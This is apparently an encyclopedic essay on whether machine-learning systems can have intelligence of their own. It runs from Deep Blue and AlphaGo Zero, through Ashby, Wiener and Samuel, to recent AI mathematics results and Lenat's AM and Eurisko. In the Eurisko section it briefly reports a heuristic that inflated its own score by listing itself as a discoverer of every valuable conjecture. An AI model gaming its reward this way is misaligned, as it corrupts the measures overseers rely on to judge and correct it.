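# Whether machine learning can yield intelligence independent of its creators

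## What does it mean for intelligence to belong to the machine?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers write a procedure by which a program adjusts itself to data, rather than writing the rules the program follows. These systems now play games, write software and answer questions well enough that many people call them intelligent. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whose intelligence that is. Some hold that it belongs to the people who design, train and test the systems, and that a machine with its own intelligence would have to work out what to do without their help. The disagreement is older than today's systems, and a chess match from the 1990s illustrates most of it.

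In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had won their first match, in Philadelphia the year before, by 4 to 2. One might fairly ask whether the intelligence behind the 1997 win belonged to the computer or to the people at IBM.

### What IBM supplied and what the machine did

IBM's programmers encoded the rules of chess, chose the symbols that stand for pieces and moves, and chose search as the method. From the position on the board, the machine follows the possible moves and successive replies for about twelve levels, and much further in some lines. A "scoring function" then gives each final position a number, which is low if the machine has lost its queen and high if it has taken the opponent's, with adjustments for pawns, mobility and much else. The machine works back from these numbers,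 selecting the highest-scoring move at each of its own turns and the lowest-scoring move at each of its opponent's, to find the move it will play. The philosopher John Searle, who described the procedure in The New York Review of Books in 1999, reported IBM's claim that the function used about 8,000 factors. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, also attributed its success to a purpose-made search chip and a database of grandmaster games.

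The help did not stop when play began. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (2008), in *IBM's Chess Players*, went through the press reports and memoirs of both matches and found people at work all over them. IBM staff moved the pieces, changed the program's parameters between games, decided whether to take a draw and resigned on the machine's behalf. Nick de Firmian, a grandmaster whom IBM had hired, wrote that he had set the opening moves for both of Deep Blue's wins in 1997, and that these gave it a large advantage before it had calculated anything. (He had an interest in saying so, of course.)

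The machine did only the calculation, evaluating about 200 million positions a second, but this produced moves that nobody at IBM had picked.

Searle thought this settled the matter, and wrote that the real contest was "between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers". The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already given the opposite answer after the 1996 match. In a passage that Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote, he said that one may congratulate IBM's team, but only as one might congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents, who did not win the games themselves. He returned to the point in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007). He granted that Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but argued that Kasparov too was drawing on hundreds of thousands of person-years of other people's chess, which had reached him through players, coaches and books.

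Dennett's comparison shows that an inherited skill can still be one's own, since otherwise no educated person would have skills of their own, but it applies less well to what happened during the match. Kasparov had advisers and computers in his hotel suite, but he decided what to do with their advice, and afterwards complained that he had listened to too much of it. Deep Blue played no part in deciding what the engineers changed between games.

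In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott rejected the complaint that the machine searched "blindly". He argued that any working explanation of intelligence will explain it by parts that are not intelligent, as neurons presumably are not. If a grandmaster's insight turned out to be an unconscious comparison with 10,000 remembered positions, a computer that made the same comparison openly would look blind, yet deserve just as much credit. McDermott's own objection was that Deep Blue could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He called it a "little bit" intelligent.

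### Narrow and general, built and learned

A system like Deep Blue is narrow AI, meaning that it does a particular kind of task and people must rework it when the task changes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system able to learn and solve problems across roughly the same range as humans. Peter Voss and two other researchers chose that term for a book title in 2002. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) says that narrow AI runs on the "external" intelligence of its programmers, while AGI would need "internal" intelligence of its own.

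Deep Blue was mostly a hand-built program, so conclusions about it do not apply to machine learning without further argument. Most current machine learning is deep learning, which uses neural networks. These consist of many layers of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running examples through the network, measuring the error, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In reinforcement learning, the program acts without model answers to copy, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards whatever earned reward.

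AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, combines the two. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random play, knowing only the rules, and within 24 hours of playing against itself reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, beating a champion program in each. IBM's team had written Deep Blue's scoring function by hand, whereas AlphaZero learned its own from the games it played, without being given values for the pieces. People still supplied the rules, the network, the search method, the reward for winning and the computers. The same training method works for all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

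Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are deep networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pre-training. Developers then train the model on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies so that it follows instructions. A reasoning model is a language model with one more round of training, largely reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, after which it writes out long intermediate working before it answers. Designers are involved at every stage, choosing the text, writing or commissioning the examples, picking the problems and deciding when the model is good enough. "Designers" here means everyone who shapes a system in these ways, including labellers, trainers and evaluators as well as programmers and data scientists.

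### The source of the skill and the judge of it

People who say that the intelligence "really" belongs to the designers may be making either of two claims.

One claim is that the system's skill came from its designers and that the system only carries it out. Testing this would mean tracing each part of the skill back to whoever or whatever found it. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a way to measure the designers' share.

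The other claim is that the intelligence lies partly in the researchers' interpretation, since they choose the task and the score and then take a high score as a sign of intelligence. Crediting a system with an ability because an observer judges that it has it is called attribution. One could test a claim of this sort by changing the task, the score or the observer and seeing whether the judgement changes. AAAI, the society of AI researchers, held a workshop on the match within the year, and two titles in its *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) touch on both claims: "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Attributing Intelligence to Humans and Machines".

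Either claim can be true without the other. If Searle is right about Deep Blue and all its skill came from IBM, and if chess is a fair test of intelligence, as many AI researchers had long believed, then the intelligence in that match was real rather than imagined by observers, but it belonged to IBM. AlphaZero's skill came largely from its own games, so it belongs to the program. If chess is a poor test, however, intelligence is only something observers attribute to AlphaZero.

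Observers do change their minds about whether a task requires thought, and they can do so without any change in the machine that performs it. In 1996, The Spokesman-Review quoted one who had watched computers improve: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

The abilities a player attributes to a machine can even affect the result of a game. Late in the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov resigned in a position where later analysis found he could have forced a draw. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis relay the explanation that he assumed such a powerful machine must have calculated everything, and so did not look for the draw. After the same game he suspected that a person had been involved and asked to see the machine's printouts. The press carried allegations that IBM had been giving it human help, because some of its moves had looked too human for a computer.

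The judge plays a larger part with AGI because nobody has agreed on the test. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compare definitions of AGI and find that each depends on somebody's view of which tasks are worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail this test. A group at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of its definition.

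This is good evidence that people choose the test for intelligence, but much weaker evidence that they invent the result. Wozniak chose making coffee as his test, but whether a machine passes depends on what it does.

### Four kinds of independence

"Independent of its creators" is as vague as "intelligent". Voss and Jovanović, for example, call for systems that adapt by themselves, improve from experience and start actions unprompted, but a system might do one of these without the others. The four senses below are this report's own classification, and the chess examples only clarify what each one means.

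- Independence in performance: the system does a task better than its designers can. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, which none of the engineers who built it could have done.
- Independence in adaptation: the system copes with situations its designers did not prepare it for, without their help. A chess program would have it if somebody changed the rules halfway through a game and it worked out how to go on.
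- Independence in development: the system improves its own methods, training or software without human engineers. A Deep Blue with this ability would have made its own changes between games.
- Independence in goals: the system sets its own problems and its own standards of success. A chess program would have it if it gave up chess for some other problem, and decided for itself what would count as solving that.

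AlphaZero is a useful test case for these definitions. It clearly has independence in performance. It lacks independence in development because, although its play improved through games against itself, its developers fixed the training procedure and AlphaZero never altered it.

As a test of adaptation, Dennett discusses former world chess champion Bobby Fischer's proposal to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, in mirror image for the two sides. This would make nearly all memorised openings useless, so players would have to work out more of their moves during the game. Dennett did not think it at all clear whether humans or computers would benefit, since that depends on which relies more on memory. A fair comparison requires removing prepared knowledge from both sides, as this proposal does.

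Dennett also wrote that computers do not know when to accept a draw. He saw that decision as the one point where the rest of life affects a game, because time is short and other things matter more. In the fifth game of their 1996 match, Kasparov offered Deep Blue a draw. The program had no way of responding, so its operator refused "in the interests of science", which was the operator's reason to play on and not the program's. Deep Blue went on to lose.

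### Consciousness, and the range of answers

None of the four kinds of independence requires consciousness. Searle's main argument concerns consciousness and understanding, though it is easy to mistake for an argument about ability. He imagines a man who knows no chess, locked in a room with a rule book. The man receives symbols and looks up which ones to send back, and if the book is good enough, he wins games without understanding anything about them. Searle concludes that no computer understands chess merely by running a program. But he grants, for the sake of argument, every prediction about what computers will be able to do, because his point would stand even if all of them came true. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a machine that adapts, improves itself and outperforms everyone who built it. Researchers who define AGI by what a system accomplishes also leave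 consciousness out, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe of the Google DeepMind group.

Answers to whether machine learning can give a machine intelligence of its own range from "it already has" to "nothing could". The Google DeepMind group classed ChatGPT in 2023 as "emerging" AGI, the lowest of its five levels. Others expect the rest to come from larger networks, more data and more computing power. They can appeal to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods which exploit more computation tend to beat systems built on researchers' own ideas of how thinking works. If Sutton is right, progress comes from designers putting less of their own thinking into the system. Voss and Jovanović believe that present-day deep learning will not lead to AGI, and that AGI needs a different approach, in which the system learns continuously after it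 leaves its makers. Searle denies that running a program could be enough, but he sees no objection in principle to artificial hardware that duplicates the brain's power to cause consciousness. He is nevertheless often placed among those who hold that no machine can have intelligence of its own.

Some of these people disagree less about the machines than it seems. Those who call ChatGPT an early AGI are mostly describing its performance across many tasks, whereas Voss and Jovanović ask for adaptation. The two sides could accept every measurement of the same model and still reach opposite conclusions about it.

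## Can a machine outdo the people who designed it?

The best-known reason for answering no comes from Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to do. Many later readers have added the word "only" to the second claim. She also wrote that the engine could follow an analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

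The mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in 1950, in the article that introduced his imitation game, now called the Turing test. Some people take her objection to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This reply is weak, since careless people are easily surprised. His better reply was that the objection rests on the false assumption that people see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it. For example, the rules of chess are easy to learn and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can. A designer can therefore build something into a machine without knowing what will follow from it.

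Turing also proposed that engineers could program less into a machine by writing a simple program, something like a child's mind, and then educating it with rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the pupil. He compared the process to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

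### Variation and selection

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), asked this question in a 1952 article, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" He thought it could, through random variation followed by selection, as in evolution.

If the designer of a chess machine specifies every move, the machine has only his ideas about chess and can improve on him only by being quicker and never forgetting. He could instead connect a source of random events, such as a counter that clicks with radioactive decay, and let it alter how the machine plays. Most alterations will make the play worse, but a few may make it better than anything he could have thought of. Because he does not know which, he adds a procedure that plays the altered versions against each other, keeps the winners and alters those again, so he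 only has to be able to tell who won and does not have to understand the winning strategy.

Information theory, which Ashby drew on, gives a rough measure of what the games contribute. Picking one strategy out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers if each answer halves the number of strategies left, because 2^10 is 1,024. The designer cannot supply those answers by inspecting the strategies, since he would already have to be the better player. They can come from the results of games, although luck affects any single game and in practice it will take far more than ten games.

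The editor of Ashby (1956), a later article on amplifying intelligence, writes in a note that producing possible moves is easy and no sign of great intelligence, whereas picking the right one is hard. If intelligence is essentially selection, a machine that selects for us can have more of it than its designer. That is a big assumption, but someone who rejects it can still accept that the machine would win.

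In chess, the selection comes from the rules. The designer chose the game and wrote in its rules, but a checkmate counts even if he would never have found it. In Turing's version, the experimenter selects by his own judgement, and his limits matter more because he may punish a good move that he mistakes for a blunder. He need not be as good as his pupil (a diving coach can recognise a dive that she could never perform), but he must recognise quality when it appears. Ashby's argument is therefore strongest where there is a reliable test that is easy to run, and much weaker where the only test is somebody's opinion.

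### Wiener and Samuel

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, used such programs to dispute the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

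Wiener explained how a game-playing machine can learn to beat its programmer. The simplest game-playing machine uses a scoring function like Deep Blue's, with a fixed weight for each factor. A learning machine stops from time to time, reviews the games it has played, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He granted that the list of factors was rigid, but found originality in the machines' tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

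The machines' play still reflected their programmers' choices. According to Wiener, the checkers machines were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used one strategy throughout the game, and a nearly empty board calls for a different one. He was also more alarmed than impressed by what the machines could do, because people might understand a fast machine's decision only long after it had acted, when their criticism would be useless.

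Samuel rejected Wiener's case outright in a reply in *Science* that September. In the abridged passage in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he writes that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. In a later letter about a review of Wiener's work, Samuel admitted that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very hard to write something satisfactory.

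Samuel's own program was the best evidence against his argument, though he and Wiener were partly talking about different things. Samuel had put in the rules of checkers, the factors and the method of adjusting the weights. He had not put in the final weights, and he could hardly have done so, since he played worse than the program that used them. If "put in" covers everything that follows from what the programmer wrote, Samuel's slogan is true, but it would be true of any program, however well it played. If it covers only what the programmer knew, his program is a counterexample. Wiener was therefore right about performance. Samuel's denial that the machine has a will concerns goals, and a machine could beat every living checkers player without having goals of its own.

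### AlphaGo Zero

Samuel chose his program's factors himself, so critics could say that they contained his understanding of checkers. DeepMind removed that source of help in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero. Its only input was the current and recent positions of the stones on the board. From these, a neural network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win.

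AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without human games. Before each move in training, it used its network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had selected and the eventual winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which in turn produced better moves for the network to learn from.

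After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. Both opponents had started from records of human games. For comparison, DeepMind's researchers also trained a similar network on expert games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it, which suggests that learning from human games had somewhat limited its play.

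The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2018 that DeepMind's Go program had not learned from a blank slate. DeepMind had built in the rules, the tree search and a network layout suited to patterns on a grid, and the training used the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected. Researchers use the term "priors" for whatever is built into a system before it starts a task.

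Marcus correctly listed what DeepMind's engineers built into their Go program, but nothing on the list is a strategy for Go. The engineers knew the rules, the search method and the network design, and still could not play nearly as well as the program. Some of the items also proved unnecessary. AlphaZero did without the rotations and reflections. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, learned its own model of how a game unfolds instead of consulting the rules during its search, and it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. Both programs kept the tree search and a clear definition of winning. Marcus's objection is a good reason to doubt that the same method would work on problems without neat rules, but not to doubt that the program surpassed its designers at Go.

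### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a formal test. They argued that Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, rewards programmers for tricking the judges. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, rather than a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so from the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

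This standard was hard for programs of the time to meet. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own storytelling program, Brutus, failed it because they could explain how it put its stories together.

The test is far too easy for deep networks. An engineer can fully describe a network's architecture, training data and training procedure and still not know why its billions of weights produced one sentence, dull or brilliant, and not another. A network that repeatedly labels a photograph of a bus as an ostrich would pass if nobody could work out why. Accepting a general explanation, such as that training pushed the weights towards outputs of this kind, would make the test stricter, but then no trained network could pass, whatever it did.

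A designer's inability to explain a program may also reflect the designer's limited knowledge rather than the program's originality. In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, a picture made with neural networks, for $432,500. McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019), in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, recount that the French collective behind it had relied largely on code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received neither credit nor money from the sale. People who borrow their code are presumably less able than most to explain what it does, but that doesn't make the picture more original. McCormack and colleagues thought the technique closer to mimicry than to intelligence. In their view, saying that an AI created the portrait might be literally true, but it grants the software little more autonomy than saying "a word processor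 created a letter". They were more willing to count a program as part-author when it changes itself in response to what it encounters and does things its programmer never anticipated.

Researchers may also learn to explain a system only after it has been built. If they worked out exactly how AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves, it would fail the Lovelace Test but still win just as many games.

### Problems that nobody had solved

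Open problems in mathematics are a better test of Lovelace's claim, because the designers cannot have built in an answer that nobody has. Such problems are also close to what she had in mind when she said the engine could not anticipate mathematical truths.

Before crediting a machine with a new result, one has to be sure that nobody already has it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website cataloguing Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

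Later claims held up better, but companies seldom disclosed how many problems they had tried, what they had spent or how much their mathematicians had helped. OpenAI said that its system had generated the mathematical arguments in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and that people had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, but outsiders could not verify this division of work.

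In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to test rigorously whether AI models could settle open mathematical conjectures. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems on his site that were still open in August 2026, choosing conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance. It could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier, but not the internet.

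They tested five models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved 2 of the 68, and the other four solved none.

One of the two contradicts what experts had suspected. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them, and the number of colours needed so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it came very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the pieces come close enough, three colours are always sufficient. The proof took 15 hours and cost $218.

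Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varying set-ups, which brought its total to 5 of the 68 problems at a cost of over $220,000. One of the added problems dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns how small the largest member can be in a set of n whole numbers where every selection of members has a different sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling from 1 gives a largest member of half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had reduced this to about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not fall below some fixed positive number. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough, although its proof does not indicate how large n must be.

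Two out of 68 is a low score, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes AI breakthroughs of this sort as "real but still fairly uncommon". It also warns that requiring a Lean proof may hide successes, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before formalising it. An earlier OpenAI proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines long in Lean. But mathematicians had already failed at all 68 problems, so Astra's two successes put it ahead of its designers despite its 66 failures. It is harder to say whether the solutions contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, though a person who spotted the change would get credit for it.

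This arrangement resembles the one Ashby described. Lean is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a system's answer is correct, and it can reject a bad proof of a theorem that no human knows how to prove. Bloom chose the problems and Epoch's staff wrote the software around the model, but neither had to be able to recognise a promising line of argument.

That score was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The record includes solutions from any source, even those found without AI, so the total is not a score for any one model.

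On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. Many consider the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the most important open problem in mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called OpenAI's October result on a weaker version of the hypothesis "a colossal shock", and thought the new proof several orders of magnitude more shocking.

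Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, including one with a second, independently written proof checker, and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Agreement between separately written checkers matters because no person could read the whole proof and a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) points out.

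Alpöge's part in the work makes the result harder to use as evidence of what Claude can do alone. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a collaboration of about six weeks in which he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so one of its designers, in the broad sense, was involved throughout. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he does not yet understand all of the proof. Anthropic benefits from that account, but it is hard to see how he could have supplied arguments he does not yet understand. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still did not prove the central inequality.

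This is a different kind of opacity from the one in the Lovelace Test. Unlike a network's weights, which do not give reasons for its output, the Lean proof contains all of its reasoning, but it is hard to follow because it is 17 million lines long.

More results followed within days. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used the model Gemini 4 Carbon to prove that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it, with minimal human involvement in finding the proof. The proof for flat shapes dates from 1955. The site also quotes Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who notes that people had already posed all of these problems. Adamczewski and Bloom have the same reservation about their own benchmark, which tests the ability to solve problems but not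 to find them.

People dispute how to divide the credit even when the machine did most of the work. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) raises this question about a solution that OpenAI's agents proposed after 88 hours, building on years of human research. Astra had also learned from other people's mathematics. But its designers and everyone else who had tried those problems had access to the same mathematics, so it cannot explain why Astra succeeded where they had not.

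Machine learning has therefore already produced independence in performance, and the Erdős results are better evidence of it than Deep Blue. IBM's engineers knew how to judge a chess position and built a machine that did it faster, while nobody at OpenAI knew how to settle the two conjectures. One can still say, with Lovelace, that Astra did what people ordered it to do, since they designed the training and set the problem, even though they couldn't have solved it themselves.

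## Do researchers see intelligence that is not there?

A checkmate or a Lean proof is valid regardless of what anyone thinks of the program that produced it. Much AI research has no such test. Instead, the researcher who wrote the program judges whether its output is intelligent, often after spending years on the program and hoping that it is.

The classic case is AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University in 1976, which appeared to discover mathematics by itself.

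### AM and its discoveries

AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, equality and bags, which are like sets but can contain the same item more than once. The concepts did not include numbers. Each concept was a kind of form, with blanks for a definition, examples, generalisations and a score for its usefulness, and Lenat left most of the blanks empty.

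He also gave AM 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for filling in the blanks and making new concepts. The program kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, with a rating and some reasons for each. It took the task with the highest rating, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and added any new tasks they produced to the list. One heuristic took an operation with two inputs and gave it the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another looked for extreme cases. Once AM had an operation that finds all the divisors of a number, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

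Steps like these took AM from sets to counting numbers, arithmetic and primes. It also produced the conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It could not prove either, and mathematicians had known both for centuries. But Lenat had not supplied any arithmetic, and people were impressed. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep".

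### Eurisko and the Traveller tournament

AM eventually stopped producing good ideas, and Lenat blamed its fixed set of heuristics, which did not suit the new fields it had reached. Its successor, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts like any others, so it could change them too. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes results in eight areas. The most famous is a science-fiction wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules run to more than a hundred pages, and the better design usually wins.

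Lenat entered 146 concepts for the game by hand, including weapons, armour and types of damage. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's own designers had calculated to be best. Eurisko varied this fleet and simulated battles between the versions, each taking 2 to 30 minutes. It then compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into rules for designing the next fleet. This is Ashby's variation and selection, except that the results of earlier battles also guide later variations.

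The fleets drifted towards many small, slow, heavily armoured ships, and the final one had 96. Some of the design exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first such hit left enough people to run the ship. In another simulated battle, one side had only a lifeboat left, which was so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. Every later fleet included a ship like it.

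Most of the other entrants brought about twenty big ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5. After the fourth exchange, Eurisko's side had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Eurisko's fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes, and a completely different Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand.

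After every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat went through what Eurisko had produced, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognized the value of some it had underrated and caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of time.

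Researchers rarely claim most of the credit for themselves rather than for their programs, which makes Lenat's account more believable. But his figure is still a guess. A second run without the daily weeding would have tested it, but he doesn't report one.

Eurisko also had a problem assigning credit. One of its heuristics quickly reached a score of almost 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat examined it excitedly but could not see why it scored so well until he watched it run. Whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Someone who looked only at the scores would have thought it was the best heuristic in the system.

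### Why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's earlier program as an example of what was wrong with AI research. They found its techniques obscure despite its impressive performance. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they describe a common pattern in which a researcher builds a complex program and publishes a theory of how it works, but the theory does not match the program in detail. Readers accept the theory because the program runs, even though the program may get its results in some other way.

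This is a serious problem for AM, because the exciting claim was about how it worked. Many programs can print a list of primes, so AM's list was interesting only if general rules of thumb had led to it. If the code for some crucial step was more specific than its English description, the printout would look the same. Lenat agreed with the article's moral, though he wished it had examined someone else's program.

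Lenat had by then changed his mind about why AM worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and Brown moved much of the credit from the heuristics to the representation, the form in which the program stored its concepts. Each definition in AM was a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. The code for "a set of sets", for instance, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. If the program replaces "set" with "list" throughout, it gets the code for a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea.

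Lisp has close ties to mathematics and can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change to one useful definition often produces another. AM was really exploring short Lisp programs, a large share of which happened to mean something to a mathematician. Lenat wrote that this makes its success look "much more like a fluke".

He had good evidence for this. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the share of worthwhile results fell. When he first tried making the same kinds of changes to heuristics, some of which had parts more than a page long, the results were terrible. He and his colleagues then split the heuristics into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and good results returned. The operations that changed the code had stayed much the same, so the improvement must have come mainly from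 the representation. He also came to think that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because he had supplied bags at the start, and they are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

Lenat had therefore given AM a lot of help without knowing it. The effect on an observer is much the same as if he had hidden the primes in the program and pretended to be surprised when they came out.

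Other researchers disagreed about AM. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a success in its behaviour but a failure in its method, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. Haase was kinder to Lenat because he had at least gone back to explain his program's problems, whereas most AI projects got a handful of examples and brief fame. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that very little later work had built on the apparent breakthrough. That fits Lenat's explanation, since a method that depends on a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics will be hard to extend, but researchers also abandon good ideas when fashions change.

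### Wishful names

In 1976, the year Lenat finished AM, Drew McDermott's "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believing that the programs understood or had goals. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that a programmer instead call the procedure something like G0034 and see whether anyone still thinks it understands.

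Suppose a program has a procedure called UNDERSTAND. Given the sentence "Ann gave Bob a book", the procedure finds "gave" in a table of verbs and records that Bob now has the book and Ann does not. Asked who has the book, the program answers "Bob", and an observer could easily say that it understood the sentence. But given "Ann gave Bob a cold", it records that Bob now has the cold and Ann does not. The name UNDERSTAND makes this look like an odd lapse in a program that generally understands English. If the procedure were called G0034, it would be obvious that the error follows from the table of verbs.

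McDermott's own example was the General Problem Solver, a well-known program of the 1950s that solved puzzles. He thought it would have caused less excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

Renaming a procedure removes a reason to believe that it understands, but it cannot show that the procedure does not understand, since the code is the same. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers still routinely publish tests of "understanding" and "reasoning", and that OpenAI has described its o1 models as thinking before they answer. Such words may turn out to be accurate, but that requires evidence.

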